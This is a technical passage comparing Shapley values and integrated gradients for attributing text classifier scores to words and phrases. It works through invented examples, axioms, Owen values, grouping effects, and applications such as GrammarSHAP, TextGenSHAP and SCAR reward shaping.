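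The axiom is too strong for text. Together with completeness, it forces all attributions to have the same sign, but a review that calls a film "well acted but dull" contains both praise and blame. Salek and Enguehard present a proof that their path satisfies the axiom, yet in some cases no path can. If a classifier adds +2 for "acted" and −1 for "dull", the slopes are the same everywhere, so every path returns +2 and −1. This violates the axiom because the absolute values add up to 3 while the score changes by 1.

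*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) drops the path and returns to a single gradient at the real input, using the gradient's length as the token's influence. On next-word prediction and translation, the two variants that track the model's whole output distribution beat established gradient-based methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. But a length has no sign, so the score could mark "not" as influential without showing whether it pushed the verdict towards praise or blame. The scores also aren't shares of a total.

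## Why the two formulas can rank the same words differently

With the same model, sentence and filler, the Shapley values of "worth" and "watching" in "not worth watching" are both 0, while IG gives them −1 and +0.5. The scores differ because the two formulas take different routes from the empty text to the full sentence.

### Along the edges or through the middle

The possible settings of the three word dials form a cube, whose eight corners are the eight coalitions. Each order in which the words can join is a route along three edges, from the corner where every dial is at 0 to the corner where every dial is at 1. The Shapley value averages over all six of these routes, while IG follows the diagonal through the interior between the same two corners.

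Only one word's input changes along an edge of the cube, so, as with Sequential IG, that word's contribution depends only on the classifier's scores at the two ends. Shapley values therefore depend only on the classifier's scores at the corners. Integrated gradients follows the diagonal, where all the words' inputs change together, so how it divides credit among the words depends on the slopes inside the cube.

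Splitting the players into smaller ones turns Shapley values into IG scores in the limit. Sundararajan and Najmi divide each input into $m$ small players, each of which moves the input by $1/m$ of its full distance. Each order in which the players join then traces a staircase through a grid inside the cube. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, describe these staircases as random walks that concentrate around the diagonal as the grid gets finer. If the function is smooth, the Shapley values of the small players, added up for each input, approach the IG scores as $m$ grows. Economists call the limit the Aumann-Shapley method, after the formula for a continuous mass of players.

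For "not worth watching" the totals are easy to calculate. "Worth" receives $-1 + 1/m$, and the other two words share the rest.

| Players per word | not | worth | watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Shapley value) | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −3.75 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| 10 | −3.55 | −0.9 | +0.45 |
| no limit (IG) | −3.5 | −1 | +0.5 |

With two players per word, some coalitions contain "worth" at half strength, which no written text can contain. The entire change from 0 to −1 comes from the network's scores for such inputs.

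A method can also start from whole words and move several together. In *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026) put the features in a random order, divide them into groups of a chosen size, and apply IG within each group while the rest of the input stays fixed. Groups of one give the Shapley value, and a single group of everything gives IG. In their image experiments, even large groups gave results very similar to estimated Shapley values. Moving two words at a time in "not worth watching" still gives exactly −4, 0 and 0, because the squared term in the invented network is zero until the third word is added.

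### The gap for one word

The corner scores can be extended to the whole cube without using the network again. Guillermo Owen introduced this extension in 1972. As set out in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it is

$$\bar g(t_1,\dots,t_n) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} \Big[\prod_{j \in S} t_j \prod_{j \notin S} (1-t_j)\Big]\, v(S)$$

This multilinear interpolation matches the network at every corner and changes linearly with each dial when the others stay fixed. With every dial at $t$, it equals the average score of texts that keep each word independently with probability $t$. *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) uses this property for sampling. At $t = 0.5$, the interpolation is the plain average of the eight scores for "not worth watching", −0.25, while the network's own score with every word at half strength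 is +0.13.

Owen proved that integrating the slope of the interpolation along the diagonal gives the Shapley value:

$$\phi_k = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \bar g}{\partial t_k}(t,\dots,t)\,dt$$

The interaction terms give a short proof. In these terms, the interpolation is the sum of $m(T)\prod_{j \in T} t_j$ over all sets $T$. On the diagonal, each set that contains word $k$ adds $m(T)\,t^{|T|-1}$ to the slope for that word, which integrates to $m(T)/|T|$, the equal share that the axioms require. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified $O(n^2)$ Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) points to another proof, which uses the integral of $t^s(1-t)^{n-1-s}$. This integral equals $s!\,(n-1-s)!/n!$, the weight in the subset form of the Shapley formula.

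The Shapley value is therefore IG applied to the interpolation instead of the network. Subtracting one integral from the other gives the exact gap for a word, with $A_k$ as its IG score:

$$A_k - \phi_k = \int_0^1 \left[\frac{\partial g}{\partial t_k}(t,\dots,t) - \frac{\partial \bar g}{\partial t_k}(t,\dots,t)\right]dt$$

For "not worth watching", the interpolation is the invented network without the square on $t_2$:

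$$\bar g = -t_1 + t_2 - 2\,t_1t_2 + 4\,t_2t_3 - 6\,t_1t_2t_3$$

On the diagonal, the slope for "worth" is $1 + 2t - 12t^3$ in the network and $1 + 2t - 6t^2$ in the interpolation. The difference, $6t^2 - 12t^3$, integrates to 2 − 3 = −1, which is the gap between the word's integrated gradients score of −1 and its Shapley value of 0. "Not" and "watching" each have a gap of +0.5. The gaps always cancel across the sentence because both sets of scores have the same total.

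The square matters because IG divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. It splits the −6 of the three-word term into −1.5, −3 and −1.5, whereas the Shapley value splits it into three equal parts of −2. Moving the square to another word leaves all eight corner scores unchanged but gives different IG scores:

| Word with the square | not | worth | watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −4 | 0 | 0 |
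| not | −5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| worth | −3.5 | −1 | +0.5 |
| watching | −3.5 | +0.5 | −1 |

The Shapley values are −4, 0 and 0 in all four rows. IG ranks "worth" below "watching" in one network and above it in another, even though the networks give the same output for every combination of these three words and fillers.

Sun and Sundararajan prove that the methods agree for every input and baseline exactly when the function is the sum of a multilinear part, in which no variable has a power above one, and an additive part, with a separate term for each variable. The additive terms can have any shape, because both methods credit the whole change in a one-variable term to that variable. The methods can also agree on a particular sentence when the function lacks this form, because the differences in slope may cancel along the sentence's diagonal. For example, if the variables for all three words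 were squared, IG would split the −6 equally, as Shapley values do.

### Which parts of a transformer bend the score

Most current text classifiers are transformers, networks whose layers mix word vectors through attention. An attention layer computes a query vector for "not", and a key vector and a value vector for every word. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and converts these products into weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates each product and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. It then sums the value vectors using these weights.

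In the first such layer, with zero vectors as fillers and no constant offsets, the query of "not" grows in proportion to $t_1$, and the key and value of "worth" both grow in proportion to $t_2$. The dot product of that query and key is therefore proportional to $t_1t_2$, and for small dot products, the weight on "worth" rises roughly in line with it. Multiplying that part of the weight by the value vector gives a term in $t_1t_2^2$, so attention naturally produces the kind of square used in the invented network. The exponentials add higher powers, and dividing by their sum makes every weight depend on every word.

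Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's components and divides by their standard deviation. If its input were the word's vector alone, scaling that vector to 1% of its strength would also scale the standard deviation to 1%, so the output would be almost the same as at full strength. Nearly all of the word's effect would then occur at the very start of the path. In practice the model adds other vectors, such as one for the position, which make the jump more gradual, but the response is still not linear.

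The feed-forward layers are also nonlinear because they apply ReLU or a smooth variant to sums that mix several words. Multiplications by weight matrices and residual connections are linear, so they don't make the two formulas' scores differ by themselves. Explaining a probability instead of a logit adds one more nonlinearity at the output.

None of this shows how large the gap is. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, fitted ReLU networks to 10,000 simulated data points from an additive formula with five inputs, for which the two methods agree exactly. At 100 test points, the two methods' scores for the fitted networks differed only modestly. The differences were larger for a second formula, with eight inputs and several kinds of interaction, but Feng and colleagues still judged them not excessively big. These problems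 are much smaller than classifying a sentence with a transformer, so the size of the gap on text still has to be measured.

### The cube of a sum and the smaller of two inputs

Two textbook functions show the disagreement without a neural network. Both have a baseline of zero and inputs of 5 and 1.

For $(x_1+x_2)^3$ the total to divide is 216. If $x_1$ joins first it adds 125, and if it joins second it adds 216 − 1 = 215, so its Shapley value is 170. That leaves 46 for $x_2$. On the diagonal both inputs always have the same slope, so IG divides the total in proportion to the inputs and gives 180 and 36. Written with dials, the function is

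$$(5t_1+t_2)^3 = 125\,t_1^3 + 75\,t_1^2t_2 + 15\,t_1t_2^2 + t_2^3$$

The methods agree on the 125 and the 1, which each involve only one input. They differ on the two middle terms, which total 90. The Shapley value splits that total 45 to 45, and IG splits it 55 to 35.

For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ the total is 1. Along the diagonal $x_2$ is the smaller input, so small changes in $x_1$ have no effect, and IG gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. On the edges, the input that joins first adds nothing, because the minimum of a positive number and zero is zero. The input that joins second adds 1, so each input has a Shapley value of 1/2.

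The February 2020 preprint by Sundararajan and Najmi gives 2.5 and −1.5 for this case. Those figures also add up to 1, but they contradict the preprint's own definition, in which an absent input takes its baseline value. They would follow if an absent input were left out of the minimum, so that $x_1$ alone gave 5. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues gave the Shapley values for the same function at the inputs 1 and 3 as 1/2 each. The preprint's interpretation, that $x_1$ pushes the minimum up and $x_2$ pushes it down, has no basis with a zero baseline, because raising either input from zero can never lower the minimum.

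For the same function, a small change in the input can change the IG scores abruptly. With $x_2$ fixed at 1, IG gives all the credit to $x_1$ when $x_1$ is 0.99 and all of it to $x_2$ when $x_1$ is 1.01. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves that this can happen in networks with ReLU or maximum units, but not in networks whose gradient changes at a bounded rate. The Shapley values stay close to 1/2 on both sides because they are averages of score differences, and the scores barely change.

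A ReLU network can compute the minimum of $x_1$ and $x_2$ exactly, as $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are signals from two words that are both needed for a classification, IG credits only the word with the slightly weaker signal.

### Axioms that separate the methods

Both methods satisfy completeness, the dummy axiom, linearity and symmetry, so these axioms can't be used to decide which is right. Sundararajan and Najmi look for further axioms that can. They call the Shapley value with a fixed filler "baseline Shapley". Both of their uniqueness results require affine scale invariance, which means a temperature gets the same attribution in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

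Baseline Shapley also satisfies demand monotonicity, which means that if a function's output never falls as an input rises, raising that input never lowers its attribution. IG violates this for $\min(x_1, x_2)$. With $x_2$ at 1, raising $x_1$ from 0.9 to 1.1 lowers its IG attribution from 0.9 to 0, while its Shapley value rises from 0.45 to 0.5.

IG satisfies proportionality, which means that if the score depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, the attributions are proportional to the inputs. In the cube example, IG's attributions of 180 and 36 are in the ratio 5 to 1, while the Shapley values of 170 and 46 are not. Proportionality is attractive for a simple classifier that adds up one number per word and converts the total into a probability, because each word's share of the probability then matches its share of the logit.

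Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that, under some technical conditions, each method is the only one that satisfies its own list of axioms. They and the 2017 paper on IG both use results from cost-sharing theory, where a larger demand never reduces the cost and nobody's share is negative. Lundstrom and colleagues show that these results do not carry over directly to classifiers, whose scores can fall as well as rise. Attributions computed along a path that doubles back satisfy completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom, but they can be negative for an input that only ever raises the score. This refutes the 2017 claim that only averages over paths that never double back satisfy those axioms. A related counterexample undermines the step from attribution to cost sharing that Sundararajan and Najmi use to derive their uniqueness results for both IG and baseline Shapley.

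Lundstrom and colleagues fix this by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which rules out negative attributions when the score never falls as inputs move from the baseline to their actual values. With this axiom they recover the characterisation by paths for smooth functions, and for many networks with ReLU or maximum units under further conditions. They also report that in 2021 Lerma and Lucas found other single paths that satisfy all the axioms of the original IG paper, including symmetry, so the straight line is the simplest choice but not the only one.

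Schut and colleagues prove that IG, baseline Shapley and every method in their series between the two satisfy non-decreasing positivity and seven other axioms, so non-decreasing positivity gives no reason to prefer IG or baseline Shapley. Sun and Sundararajan's theorem explains why adding more shared axioms would not help. For multilinear functions with an additive part, only one method satisfies a short list of shared axioms, and the Shapley value and IG agree. Outside that class, they disagree even though both still satisfy the shared axioms.

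### Do discrete words favour the Shapley value?

Sundararajan and colleagues preferred IG in 2017 because it needs far fewer runs of the network on large inputs, and because the edge routes pass through mixtures of input and baseline that may be very unlike anything seen in training. Sundararajan and Najmi repeat the second argument for photographs, where moving along the diagonal only darkens the picture, while moving along the edges scatters black pixels over it.

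For text, this argument is weaker and may even support the opposite conclusion. A sentence with some words masked resembles the inputs used to pretrain models such as BERT, whereas the points on IG's path, which blend each word's embedding with a baseline, do not. Feng and colleagues recommend baseline Shapley for a different reason. It needs only the model's scores, so it also works for models without gradients, such as decision trees.

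Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, argue that IG needs derivatives, but text is not continuous. Embedding the words as vectors makes IG possible but may not preserve the relations among words, so IG might violate what a financial analyst expects of an explanation. They state these expectations as two axioms about substituting one word for another. If replacing the filler with a word never lowers the model's score, whatever the other words are, the word's attribution must not be negative. If replacing "stable" with "strong" never lowers the score, "strong" must not receive a lower attribution than "stable". Chen and Guo prove that baseline Shapley satisfies both axioms. In their example with FinBERT, a sentiment model for financial text, "strong" receives 0.95 and "stable" receives 0.57 in otherwise identical sentences about a company's earnings.

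Their remark about IG offers no case in which it breaks these axioms, but such a case exists. Suppose two words have dials $t_1$ and $t_2$, each position can hold only its word or its filler, and the network's score is

$$g = 6\,t_1t_2\,(t_2 - t_1)$$

The score $6\,t_1t_2^2 - 6\,t_1^2t_2$ is 0 at all four corners, so neither word changes the score of any text, and both Shapley values are 0. IG divides the first term into 2 and 4 and the second into −4 and −2, which gives the words −2 and +2. The first word gets −2 even though it never lowers the score of a text, which violates the substitution axiom.

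Chen and Guo are therefore right that IG can fail their axioms, but their explanation is not quite right. The violation comes from the points between the embedding vectors. Replacing a word by its embedding loses nothing, because the embedding is the model's actual input. If "strong" scores higher than "stable" in every sentence, it still does after the model looks up the vectors. IG keeps the weaker guarantee of non-decreasing positivity, but only if the score also doesn't fall at the intermediate points.

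A better argument for Shapley values is based on implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions. IG satisfies this requirement if "the same function" means the same score for every possible vector. But users of a text classifier can submit only words. Two classifiers that agree on every text, including texts with fillers, are interchangeable in use and have the same Shapley values, but their IG rankings can differ. This is a good reason to prefer Shapley values for explaining how a classifier treats texts. Someone studying the network as a function of vectors may still want the slopes, although it is unclear why they should be measured along the straight path from the filler.

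Chen and Guo's axioms also apply to fewer words than their examples suggest. A word must meet their condition in every context, but "strong" is good news before "earnings" and not before "headwinds". In "not worth watching", the rankings disagree on "worth" and "watching". Both words raise the classifier's score in some coalitions and lower it in others, so the axioms don't determine the sign of either word's attribution.

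Another of Chen and Guo's examples shows a practical advantage of Shapley values that does not depend on axioms. A general-purpose classifier assigns a company to an industry from the sentence "The company is a leading AI lending marketplace". The probability of "technology" is 0.56 for the full sentence, 0.82 without "lending", 0.05 without "AI" and 0.24 without either. The Shapley values are about 0.55 for "AI" and −0.22 for "lending". Chen and Guo delete the absent words outright, so all four inputs are ordinary English sentences. IG can't use this baseline, because a deleted word has no position in the sentence and so no vector where the path could start.

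## A phrase as one player or as the sum of its words

Someone reading an explanation of a film review would probably want one score for "worth watching", not one for each word. An analyst can calculate this score in two ways. The summed phrase score adds the attributions of the phrase's words. For the phrase-as-player score, the analyst goes back to the table of coalition scores, keeps only the coalitions that contain all of the phrase's words or none of them, and computes new Shapley values with the phrase as a single player. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, call the first method "indirect" and the second "direct". For Shapley values, the two methods can give different scores.

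### Two scores for the same words

In "not worth watching", "worth" and "watching" each have a Shapley value of 0, so the summed score of "worth watching" is 0. If the phrase is one player, there are two players and two orders in which they can join. The phrase adds +5 when it joins first. When it joins after "not", the score moves from −1 to −4, so the phrase adds −3. Its Shapley value is the average, +1. "Not" adds −1 when it joins first and −9 when it joins second, so its Shapley value is −5.

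Another analyst might group "not worth" instead. The scores of its two words sum to −4. Treated as one player, the phrase adds −2 to the empty text and −4 to "watching", so its score is the average, −3, which leaves −1 for "watching".

| Division into players | Shapley values |
|---|---|
| not / worth / watching | −4, 0, 0 |
| not / worth watching | −5, +1 |
| not worth / watching | −3, −1 |

The scores in every row add up to −4, so completeness gives no reason to prefer one division over another. "Watching" is scored on its own in both the first row and the last, but its score changes from 0 to −1 because the analyst joined the other two words.

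The difference comes from which orders of joining are counted. Making "worth watching" one player rules out two of the six orders, those in which "not" enters between "worth" and "watching". In those two orders, the two words together add −1 and −3. In the remaining four, they add +5 twice and −3 twice. The average is 0 over all six orders and +1 over the remaining four.

The +1 is an average of +5 and −3, and only the −3 describes the phrase's effect in this sentence. Deleting "worth watching" from the full text raises the score from −4 to −1, so the phrase lowered this review's score even though its attribution is positive. In *Dimensions of Power*, Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) define counterfactuality as the requirement that an attribution have the same sign as the leave-one-out change. They show that Shapley values can violate it, whether the players are single features or groups.

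### The size of the gap

The interaction terms give an exact formula for the difference. Let $P$ be the phrase, with every other word still a separate player, and let $m(T)$ be an interaction term whose set $T$ contains at least one word of $P$.

When each word is a separate player, every word in $T$ receives $m(T)/|T|$. The words of the phrase $P$ therefore receive a fraction $|T \cap P|/|T|$ of $m(T)$ in total, where $T \cap P$ is the set of words in both $T$ and the phrase.

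When the phrase $P$ is one player, the term appears once $P$ and all the words of $T$ outside it, written $T \setminus P$, are present. These $|T \setminus P| + 1$ players are interchangeable for this term, so they share it equally, and the phrase receives the fraction $1/(|T \setminus P|+1)$.

Subtracting the summed score from the phrase-as-player score and adding over all such sets gives

$$\text{gap}(P) = \sum_{T \cap P \neq \varnothing} m(T)\left[\frac{1}{|T \setminus P|+1} - \frac{|T \cap P|}{|T|}\right]$$

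If $T$ has $a$ words inside the phrase and $b$ outside, the bracket simplifies to

$$-\frac{b\,(a-1)}{(b+1)(a+b)}$$

The gap is zero when $b = 0$, because the phrase is credited with all of an interaction among its own words either way. It is also zero when $a = 1$, meaning the interaction involves only one word of the phrase, however many outside words it includes. The gap therefore comes only from interactions between at least two words in the phrase and at least one outside it.

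"Not worth watching" has one such interaction, the −6 for all three words. The bracket is 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6, so the gap is −1/6 × −6 = +1. Scoring the phrase as one player instead of summing its words therefore raises "worth watching" from 0 to +1 and "not worth" from −4 to −3.

The bracket is never positive, so a phrase never receives a larger share of its joint effects with outside words as a single player than as the sum of its words. Here the joint effect is negative, so the smaller share raises the phrase's score. The difference grows with the length of the phrase. If a nine-word clause and one outside word produce an effect that needs all ten words, adding up the word scores gives the clause 90% of the effect, and treating it as one player gives it half.

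The same choice arises when the tokenizer splits a single word. An analyst who computes Shapley values for tokens and adds up the values for the three pieces of "unmotivated" is scoring the word as a sum. If an effect appears only when "not" and all three pieces are present, the word receives three quarters of that effect when scored as a sum, but half when scored as one player.

The formula assumes that the words outside $P$ remain separate. If the analyst groups them too, each term is shared equally among the groups that contain any of its words, and even a one-word player's score can rise or fall. Naudot and colleagues therefore warn against comparing scores across different divisions of the same input. Each division defines a new game, so a score of −1 for "watching" in one game can't be usefully compared with a score of 0 in another.

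### Does independence justify adding?

Zafar and colleagues justify the summed score by pointing out that the attributions add up to the model's score and that explanation methods commonly assume features are independent. Neither reason is enough to justify summing Shapley values.

Completeness fixes only the total for the whole text. The divisions −4, 0, 0 and −5, +1 are both complete because each sums to −4.

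Statistical independence describes how often words occur together in a collection of texts. With a fixed filler, word frequencies don't affect the score table, which comes from running the classifier on eight inputs. If "not", "worth" and "watching" occurred independently of one another in all English writing, the three-word term would still be −6 and the gap would still be +1. Conversely, two words that always occur together leave no gap if the model only adds their effects.

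Independence matters for a separate choice, which is how to fill in the absent words. Lundberg and Lee's definition uses the model's expected output given the words that are present. If the words are independent, an analyst can fill in the absent ones without considering which others are present. In *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) compare a conditional game, in which the present features affect how the absent ones are filled in, with a marginal game, in which they do not. If the groups are independent of each other and each group is a player, the two games are the same. For summed scores, their result also requires the model to be additive across the groups.

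With that additivity, summing the scores of a phrase's words also gives the same result as scoring the phrase as one player, because no interaction crosses a group's boundary. So the claim would be correct if "independent" meant that words in different groups do not interact inside the model. That is seldom a safe assumption for a phrase in a transformer. It is more plausible for the sentences that Zafar and colleagues use as groups, although a review that ends with "I was being sarcastic" would violate it.

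### IG gives one answer

Integrated gradients has no such gap. To make "worth watching" one player, replace its two dials $t_2$ and $t_3$ with a single dial $s$ that moves both words from the filler to their own vectors. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to the shared dial is the sum of the two separate slopes:

$$\frac{d}{ds}\, g(t_1, s, s) = \frac{\partial g}{\partial t_2}(t_1, s, s) + \frac{\partial g}{\partial t_3}(t_1, s, s)$$

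IG evaluates these slopes at points where all dials have the same setting $t$. Grouping the words doesn't change these points, so integrating both sides over $t$ from 0 to 1 shows that the phrase's score equals the sum of its words' scores. This holds for phrases of any length and for any division of the text.

The invented network confirms it. With a shared dial, its score is

$$g = -t_1 + s - 2\,t_1 s + 4s^2 - 6\,t_1 s^3$$

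On the diagonal, the slope with respect to $s$ is $1 + 6t - 18t^3$, which integrates to 1 + 3 − 4.5 = −0.5. The separate scores, −1 for "worth" and +0.5 for "watching", also sum to −0.5. "Not worth" scores −4.5 either way. Zafar and colleagues are therefore right to add up IG scores, but the reason is the chain rule, not independence.

This consistency is convenient because one run of IG gives scores for words, phrases and sentences that add up. But it is not evidence that −0.5 is a good score for "worth watching". The plain gradient at the full sentence is equally consistent, with −9 and −2 for the two words and −11 for the shared dial, even though it fails completeness.

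IG's phrase score also depends on the network's gradients between the baseline and the input. The four invented networks differ only in which word's input is squared, if any. IG gives "worth watching" −0.5 when the square is on either of its words, +1 when it is on "not", and 0 when there is no square. The Shapley value of the phrase as one player is +1 in all four networks.

### The Owen value

Scoring a phrase as one player gives no scores to the words inside it. In 1977 Guillermo Owen proposed a value that does score them. The analyst first groups the players, in this case words into phrases. The Owen value then averages each word's marginal contribution over only those orders in which the members of each group enter one after another.

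If "worth" and "watching" form a group, four orders remain:

| Order of joining | not | worth | watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, worth, watching | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| not, watching, worth | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| worth, watching, not | −9 | +1 | +4 |
| watching, worth, not | −9 | +5 | 0 |
| Owen value (average) | **−5** | **+0.5** | **+0.5** |

The two words' scores now add up to +1, the score the phrase gets as a single player, and "not" gets the same −5 as in the two-player game. With Owen values, the scores of a group's members always add up to the score the group would get as one player.

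Naudot and colleagues give the general formula as a Shapley calculation in two stages, one between groups and one within the player's own group. For player $i$ in group $G$, with $M$ groups in total,

$$\omega_i = \sum_{R} \sum_{K} \frac{|R|!\,(M-|R|-1)!}{M!} \cdot \frac{|K|!\,(|G|-|K|-1)!}{|G|!} \left[ v(Q_R \cup K \cup \{i\}) - v(Q_R \cup K) \right]$$

$R$ runs over all collections of other groups, $Q_R$ contains all the players in those groups, and $K$ runs over the subsets of $G$ without $i$. For "worth", the other group can be absent or present, and so can "watching". Each of the four combinations has a weight of 1/4, and the marginal contributions +1, +5, −1 and −3 average to +0.5. The formula never uses a coalition that contains only part of another group, so scoring "not" does not require running the classifier on "not worth" with a filler in place of "watching".

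The Owen value splits each interaction term equally among the groups involved, then splits each group's share equally among the members involved. The −6 for all three words becomes −3 for "not" and −1.5 each for "worth" and "watching". This is closer to what the grammarian wanted, which was to assign the whole reversal to "not".

It also violates the symmetry axiom, since the −6 depends equally on all three words but "not" receives twice as much of it as either of the others. Naudot and colleagues check the Owen value against four classical axioms: efficiency, symmetry, the dummy axiom (their null player) and indifference to renaming. They list symmetry as the only one it lacks. Symmetry still holds between members of the same group. When words are in different groups, their relative scores depend on the analyst's grouping as well as the model, so the analyst needs to justify the grouping.

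### Trees, parsers and sampled orders

PartitionExplainer, a method in the SHAP software library, calculates Owen values down a hierarchy of nested groups. *GrammarSHAP* (Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the library's recommended method for sentiment analysis at the time. PartitionExplainer replaces absent words with [MASK] and groups tokens in a binary tree, so each group splits into two smaller ones.

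In "not worth watching", a binary tree over neighbouring words must first join either "worth" with "watching" or "not" with "worth". The choice changes the scores of the individual words:

| Words joined first | not | worth | watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (Shapley value) | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| worth, watching | −5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| not, worth | −3.5 | +0.5 | −1 |

The choice of tree matters even to someone who uses the software only for word scores. With the same model, text and filler, "watching" supports a positive verdict under one tree and a negative verdict under the other.

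Mosca and colleagues' GrammarSHAP groups words by grammar. A parser divides the sentence into nested constituents, from single words through noun phrases and verb phrases up to the whole sentence. At each level of the parse, the method treats the constituents as players and estimates their Shapley values by regression, masking or keeping each constituent as a whole. It computes each level separately, so a phrase's score need not equal the sum of its parts' scores one level below. Grouping by grammar would normally keep "worth watching" together under "not", as a person reads it, but the network may not combine the words in the same way.

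Mosca and colleagues compared three methods on a DistilBERT classifier for film reviews: GrammarSHAP, PartitionExplainer and a method they call Additive KernelSHAP, which scores every word and adds the scores up along the parse tree to get phrase scores. On 20 randomly selected reviews, run on a laptop, PartitionExplainer took an average of 2 seconds per explanation, GrammarSHAP 183 seconds and Additive KernelSHAP 3,554 seconds. In the reviews they show, which mix praise and criticism, GrammarSHAP highlighted phrases of both kinds, Additive KernelSHAP highlighted only phrases that agreed with the overall verdict, and PartitionExplainer missed detail within sentences.

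This comparison changed the filler as well as the players, so it is not clear evidence for treating phrases as players. Standard KernelSHAP replaces absent words with words from a set of background texts, while GrammarSHAP uses [MASK]. Mosca and colleagues report that their own method also highlighted only phrases that agreed with the verdict before they switched to [MASK]. The filler may therefore explain much of the improvement. The switch also made the method about 60 times faster. They judged the explanations by eye and say that a quantitative evaluation is still missing.

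A hierarchy can also show where to look in a long input. Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2023), in *TextGenSHAP*, explain the answers of a language model that reads thousands of tokens of retrieved text. Their hierarchy has passages at the top, then sentences, then words. With two levels, the procedure works like this:

- It adds whole passages in random order, masking the rest with padding tokens, and records which passages change the model's answer as they enter.
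- It keeps the passages whose score reaches a threshold, such as 10% or 30%.
- It draws new random orders. Unimportant passages still enter whole, but the words of the important ones enter one at a time, in random order within their passage.

These are the orders that the Owen value allows, except that the finer level is skipped where scores at the coarser level are small. Because a text generator can produce many different answers, Enouen and colleagues count only increases in an answer's probability. A classifier's scores include both increases and decreases, so skipping passages with small scores could miss one in which praise and criticism cancel out.

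With ten passages and 100 random orders, ordinary Shapley sampling took 12 to 20 hours per question on two T5-family models. The hierarchy reduced this time considerably, and combining it with a technique that first checks whether the model would repeat an earlier answer brought it down to about an hour or less.

Enouen and colleagues also used the passage scores to reorder search results, and measured how early the relevant passages appeared. On the Natural Questions dataset, the area under the recall curve rose from 84.2 to 88.5, although reordering by the model's attention weights did almost as well, at 88.4. On MIRACL, the area rose from 84.5 to 86.4 with labels derived from a model's answers, but fell from 80.2 to 77.3 with the original human labels. Enouen and colleagues blame the drop on the sparse human labels, which cover only ten passages per question. A variant that keeps each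 passage with a probability of only 10% did raise the area with the human labels, from 80.2 to 82.4. These tests cover only passages, the top level of the hierarchy, and don't show whether the scores of sentences and words within a passage are any good.

### Phrase scores as a training signal

Shapley values for phrases are also used in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model gives each finished text a single score, and a language model learns to write texts that score higher. The score comes only after the last token, so it gives the language model little information about which parts of the text raised it. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to divide the score among the parts of the text, and gives the language model each part's share when that part is complete.

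The players are tokens for very short outputs, constituents from a parser for medium ones, and sentences for long ones. The value function is the reward model's score for the text with blanks in place of the absent parts. Since exact Shapley values would still need too many runs, Cao and colleagues approximate them with Owen values over a hierarchy that a heuristic parser builds. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much of the reward the language model receives along the way and how much at the end.

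Suppose the invented sentiment classifier served as the reward model for a language model that wrote "not worth watching". If "worth watching" were one constituent, the language model would receive a reward of −5 after "not" and +1 after "watching". With single words as players, it would receive −4 after "not" and 0 after each of the other two words.

Cao and colleagues prove that dividing the reward this way leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. The result depends on completeness, which means that the shares for a finished text add up to its original reward. The texts with the highest total therefore remain the same. This holds for any complete division and any grouping, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer Shapley values or a particular grouping.

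The case for Shapley values in SCAR has to come from how fast the language model learns. In experiments on sentiment control, summarisation and following instructions, Cao and colleagues report that SCAR converges faster and reaches higher final rewards than giving a single reward at the end or splitting the reward according to attention weights. This shows that the shares are useful for training, but it is only indirect evidence that they describe the reward model correctly, since a rough but timely signal can also speed up learning.

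### Phrases in financial texts

Chen and Guo use phrases as players from the start, because a phrase such as "gross margin" has a financial meaning that its words lack. In their example, FinBERT gives a sentence about a company reporting strong earnings for this quarter a sentiment score of 0.94, on a scale from −1 to 1. It gives the reference sentence, about a "financial statement for this year", a score of −0.04.

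Three players share the difference of 0.98. "Strong" receives 0.95, "earnings" 0.05 and "for this quarter" −0.02. The last score compares the whole phrase with "for this year". Treating the phrase as one player avoids separate scores for "for" and "this", which would mean little to an analyst.

Replacing "strong" with "stable" also raises the score of the neighbouring word, "earnings", from 0.05 to 0.34. Chen and Guo explain that "stable" is vague until the reader knows what is stable, so the two words have a joint effect, which they share. If "stable earnings" were one player, it would keep the whole joint effect, but a separate interaction score would be needed to show how much of the phrase's score came from combining the words.

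Phrase scores also helped Chen and Guo diagnose an error. A general-purpose classifier gave a description of the Voleon Group, an investment firm that uses machine learning, a 64% probability of belonging to technology and a 14% probability of belonging to finance. For the technology class, "artificial intelligence and machine learning" scored 0.50, "quantitative investment management" −0.09 and "trading strategies" about 0.02. For the finance class, the two financial phrases scored only 0.11 and 0.06. They conclude that the model responds too weakly to financial vocabulary and might need further training on it.

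Chen and Guo's largest players each contain all the text under one heading in the risk section of a company's annual report. Listed companies in the United States describe their main risks in this section, usually under about five headings. Chen and Guo asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to rate the risk described in the section from 0 to 10, and averaged the Shapley values over 30 runs because the model's ratings vary from call to call.

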